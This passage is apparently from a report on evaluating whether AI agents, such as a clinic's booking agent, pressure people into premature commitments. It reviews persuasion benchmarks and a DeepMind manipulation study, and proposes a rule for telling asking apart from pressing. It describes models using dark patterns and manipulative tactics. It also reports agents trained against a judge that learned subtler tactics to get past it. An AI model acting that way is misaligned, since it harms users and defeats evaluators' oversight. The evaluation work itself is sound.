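Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, sent 660 prompts to 14 language models and used three other models to check the replies for dark patterns. They found dark patterns in 48% of cases, though they had written the prompts to provoke such behavior. Each model gave one reply per prompt, so the test scores tactics within a reply and can't detect an agent asking twice. Its six categories include flattery and favoring the developer's own products, but not pushing for a commitment. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that agents built for other businesses may behave badly in other ways,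 such as nagging and *confirmshaming*, which means making people feel bad about declining.

OpenAI's MakeMePay is closer to the subject. Inspect's *Make Me Pay* describes a test in which one model plays a con artist and tries to get a donation from another model, the "mark", which has $100. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) ran it on newer models, including GPT-5, and scored each by the average amount the mark gave. The money isn't real, so the score depends entirely on what the mark writes. The score in a companion test, MakeMeSay, also depends on what the other model writes, because the model under test has to get it to say a secret codeword without noticing.

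In MakeMePay, one model tries to get another to give it money. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) adapted the test for human players, who were told that no real money was at stake. The agent was instructed to get the money "as soon as possible", but players couldn't finalize a decision before the seventh of ten rounds. Even with human players, the test therefore measures how well a model can press when told to. It can't show whether a booking agent with ordinary instructions would press patients, or how early patients would give in.

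A low score on a persuasion test doesn't show that a model won't press for premature commitments either. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares nine automated tests, including both of OpenAI's, on the same 15 models. The rankings agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.25 among the eight reliable tests, and seven different models came first on at least one test. This is partly because some models refuse to play a con artist, and a refusal scores zero. Such a model might still be willing to book dental appointments, and its zero is little evidence of how it would do so. The paper concludes that these scores mix a model's ability to persuade with its willingness to persuade.

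#### Tactics and actions in the same study

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, comes closest to the protocol described here because it measures both what the agent does and what people do afterwards. The study tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some people talked to a version with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a version with the same goal but no such instructions, and the rest read information cards that favored one side.

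In the conversations about public policy, a language model checked each of the agent's replies for eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. But the two versions changed people's minds and behavior to a similar extent on most measures, and appeals to guilt or fear were associated with less change. An evaluator who looked only at results would therefore miss much of the pressure, especially when it fails.

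The study also recorded two kinds of commitment from each person. One was in principle, such as being willing to sign a petition. The other involved money that people believed was theirs, such as donating part of a bonus.

| Commitment | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated part of a bonus | 15% | 15% | 12% |
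| Wanted to see a financial adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Staked a bonus on the chosen investment | 62% | 60% | 52% |

On public policy, talking to the AI significantly increased willingness to sign but not donations. On investments, it significantly increased the money people staked but not their interest in an adviser. An evaluator who had measured only the choices involving money, or only the others, would have found a significant effect in one area and none in the other. The two kinds of choice also differ in other ways, so the results don't show that statements in principle are worthless. Every choice came right after the conversation, so the study can't show who would have kept a promise a week later. Its eight tactics also don't include asking too early, asking again after a refusal or failing to mention a cost.

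The next table compares these tests with two from earlier sections.

| Evaluation | Who responds to the agent | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Kran and colleagues' DarkBench | Nobody | Tactics in one reply |
| MakeMePay | A language model | Words: the amount it says it will give |
| MakeMeSay | A language model | Words: whether it says the codeword |
| Sabour and colleagues | People | Words: which option they say they prefer |
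| *IB-RL* | A language model | A simulated action: adding a contact |
| Akbulut and colleagues | People | Tactics, stated commitments and immediate actions |

AI companies' own risk policies don't fill the gap. In 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of the company's main framework for severe risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation, but it calls the approach "exploratory" and focuses mainly on harms like election interference. It also argues that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. That argument has some force for commitments, since only real customers can keep or break a promise, but monitoring finds the pressure after people have experienced it.

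### Simulated users and model judges

A simulated patient can't miss an appointment next week, so simulated users are suitable for the transcript measures but not for the follow-up. As a partial substitute, an evaluator could take each simulated patient who agrees, give a fresh copy the same background and the full list of costs, but not the conversation, and ask whether it would book. If many copies decline what the originals accepted, the agent may have rushed the originals. It may also have made a good case that the copies never heard, so someone should read those conversations before drawing a conclusion. The evaluator should also check, on a sample of real patients, whether the substitute predicts actual withdrawals.

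Even the transcript measures can change when users are simulated. When Akbulut and colleagues had a language model play the participants, the share of replies with a manipulative tactic rose from 30.3% to 64.5% for the version told to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% for the other. The version told to manipulate had the higher share with both human and simulated participants. Simulated users may therefore be good enough for identifying which of two agents is pushier, but not for estimating how often real patients will face pressure.

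Language models are also unreliable judges of subtle pressure. The judge in the DeepMind study was 94.8% accurate on clear examples, measured against experts' labels, but 57.3% accurate on a harder set, measured against laypeople's labels. The lower figure doesn't represent its accuracy in ordinary use, because the researchers built the harder set from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and it contained no obvious negatives. People found these cases difficult too. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, experts' agreement with the judge was 0.15, and their agreement with laypeople was slightly below 0.

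Evaluators can make a judge's answers easier to check by asking about events instead of impressions. Two readers can check whether the agent stated the $40 fee before the patient agreed, but they often can't check whether the agent was manipulative. Developers should also keep the judge they use for evaluation out of training. Some of the agents that Williams and colleagues trained learned subtler tactics to get past a judge, and an agent that does this would tend to pass a test by the same judge.

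### The line between asking and pressing

Evaluators could identify pressing by what the agent relies on to get a commitment rather than by its tone, since a firm request can be honest and a gentle agent can still rush someone. By this test, an agent is pressing when it seeks a yes that depends on the person lacking a relevant fact, an answer they asked for, or an easy way to refuse. A request that doesn't depend on any of these is not pressing, even if it is direct.

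To apply this to a transcript, the evaluator checks that the agent stated the listed costs before asking for a commitment, and answered the person's questions or admitted that it couldn't. Any deadline or consequence the agent mentioned has to be real. After a clear refusal, the agent may ask once more, but only if it can offer something new that addresses the person's reason for refusing. The sales agent's instructions in *IB-RL* similarly allow "at most one light retention attempt with new value".

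Like the FCC's rule on misleading sales calls, this line doesn't depend on intent. It also doesn't depend on whether the influence is hidden, which is another common mark of manipulation. An agent that asks for the same thing six times can cross this line while being quite open about what it wants.

In the first of two invented calls from a dental clinic, the agent says, "You're due a checkup. It takes half an hour and costs $90, and there's a $40 fee if you miss it without telling us. Shall I book you in for Tuesday at ten?" The patient says no, because they work on Tuesdays. The agent replies, "I also have Thursday at five. That's the last evening slot this month. Would you like it?" The patient says, "Yes, Thursday's fine."

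In the other call, the agent says it's lovely to speak to the patient and offers to pencil them in for Tuesday. The patient asks what it costs. "Don't worry about that now," the agent says warmly. "The team will go through everything when you come in. So, Tuesday at ten?" The patient says, "I suppose so," and the agent tells them they're all set.

On the Thursday call, the agent was asking rather than pressing, provided the slot it offered really was the last one, which an evaluator can check in the clinic's calendar. The patient knew the costs, and the agent's second request dealt with their reason for refusing the first. A judge looking for urgency and repeated requests would probably still flag the call, because the agent asked on its first turn, asked again after a no, and mentioned that the slot was scarce. On the Tuesday call, the agent was pressing, even though the call contains no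 threat, false statement or refusal. It avoided a direct question about the price, never mentioned the fee, and took "I suppose so" as a booking.

Some cases are hard to judge. A charity's agent might truthfully say that a child will go hungry tonight without a donation. This fact is relevant, but it can also make refusing very uncomfortable, and reasonable people will disagree about whether refusal is still easy. Evaluators will also disagree about which costs belong on the list. One way to decide is to ask past customers what they wish they had known.

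Evaluators can use the follow-up data to check whether the line between asking and pressing is in a useful place. If it is, people whose conversations fall on the pressing side should withdraw more often when the clinic offers them an easy exit. With about 100 commitments of each kind, an evaluator would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a withdrawal rate of 25% after pressing and 10% after asking. If the rates are about the same, the evaluator should look at regret and recall before trusting the labels.
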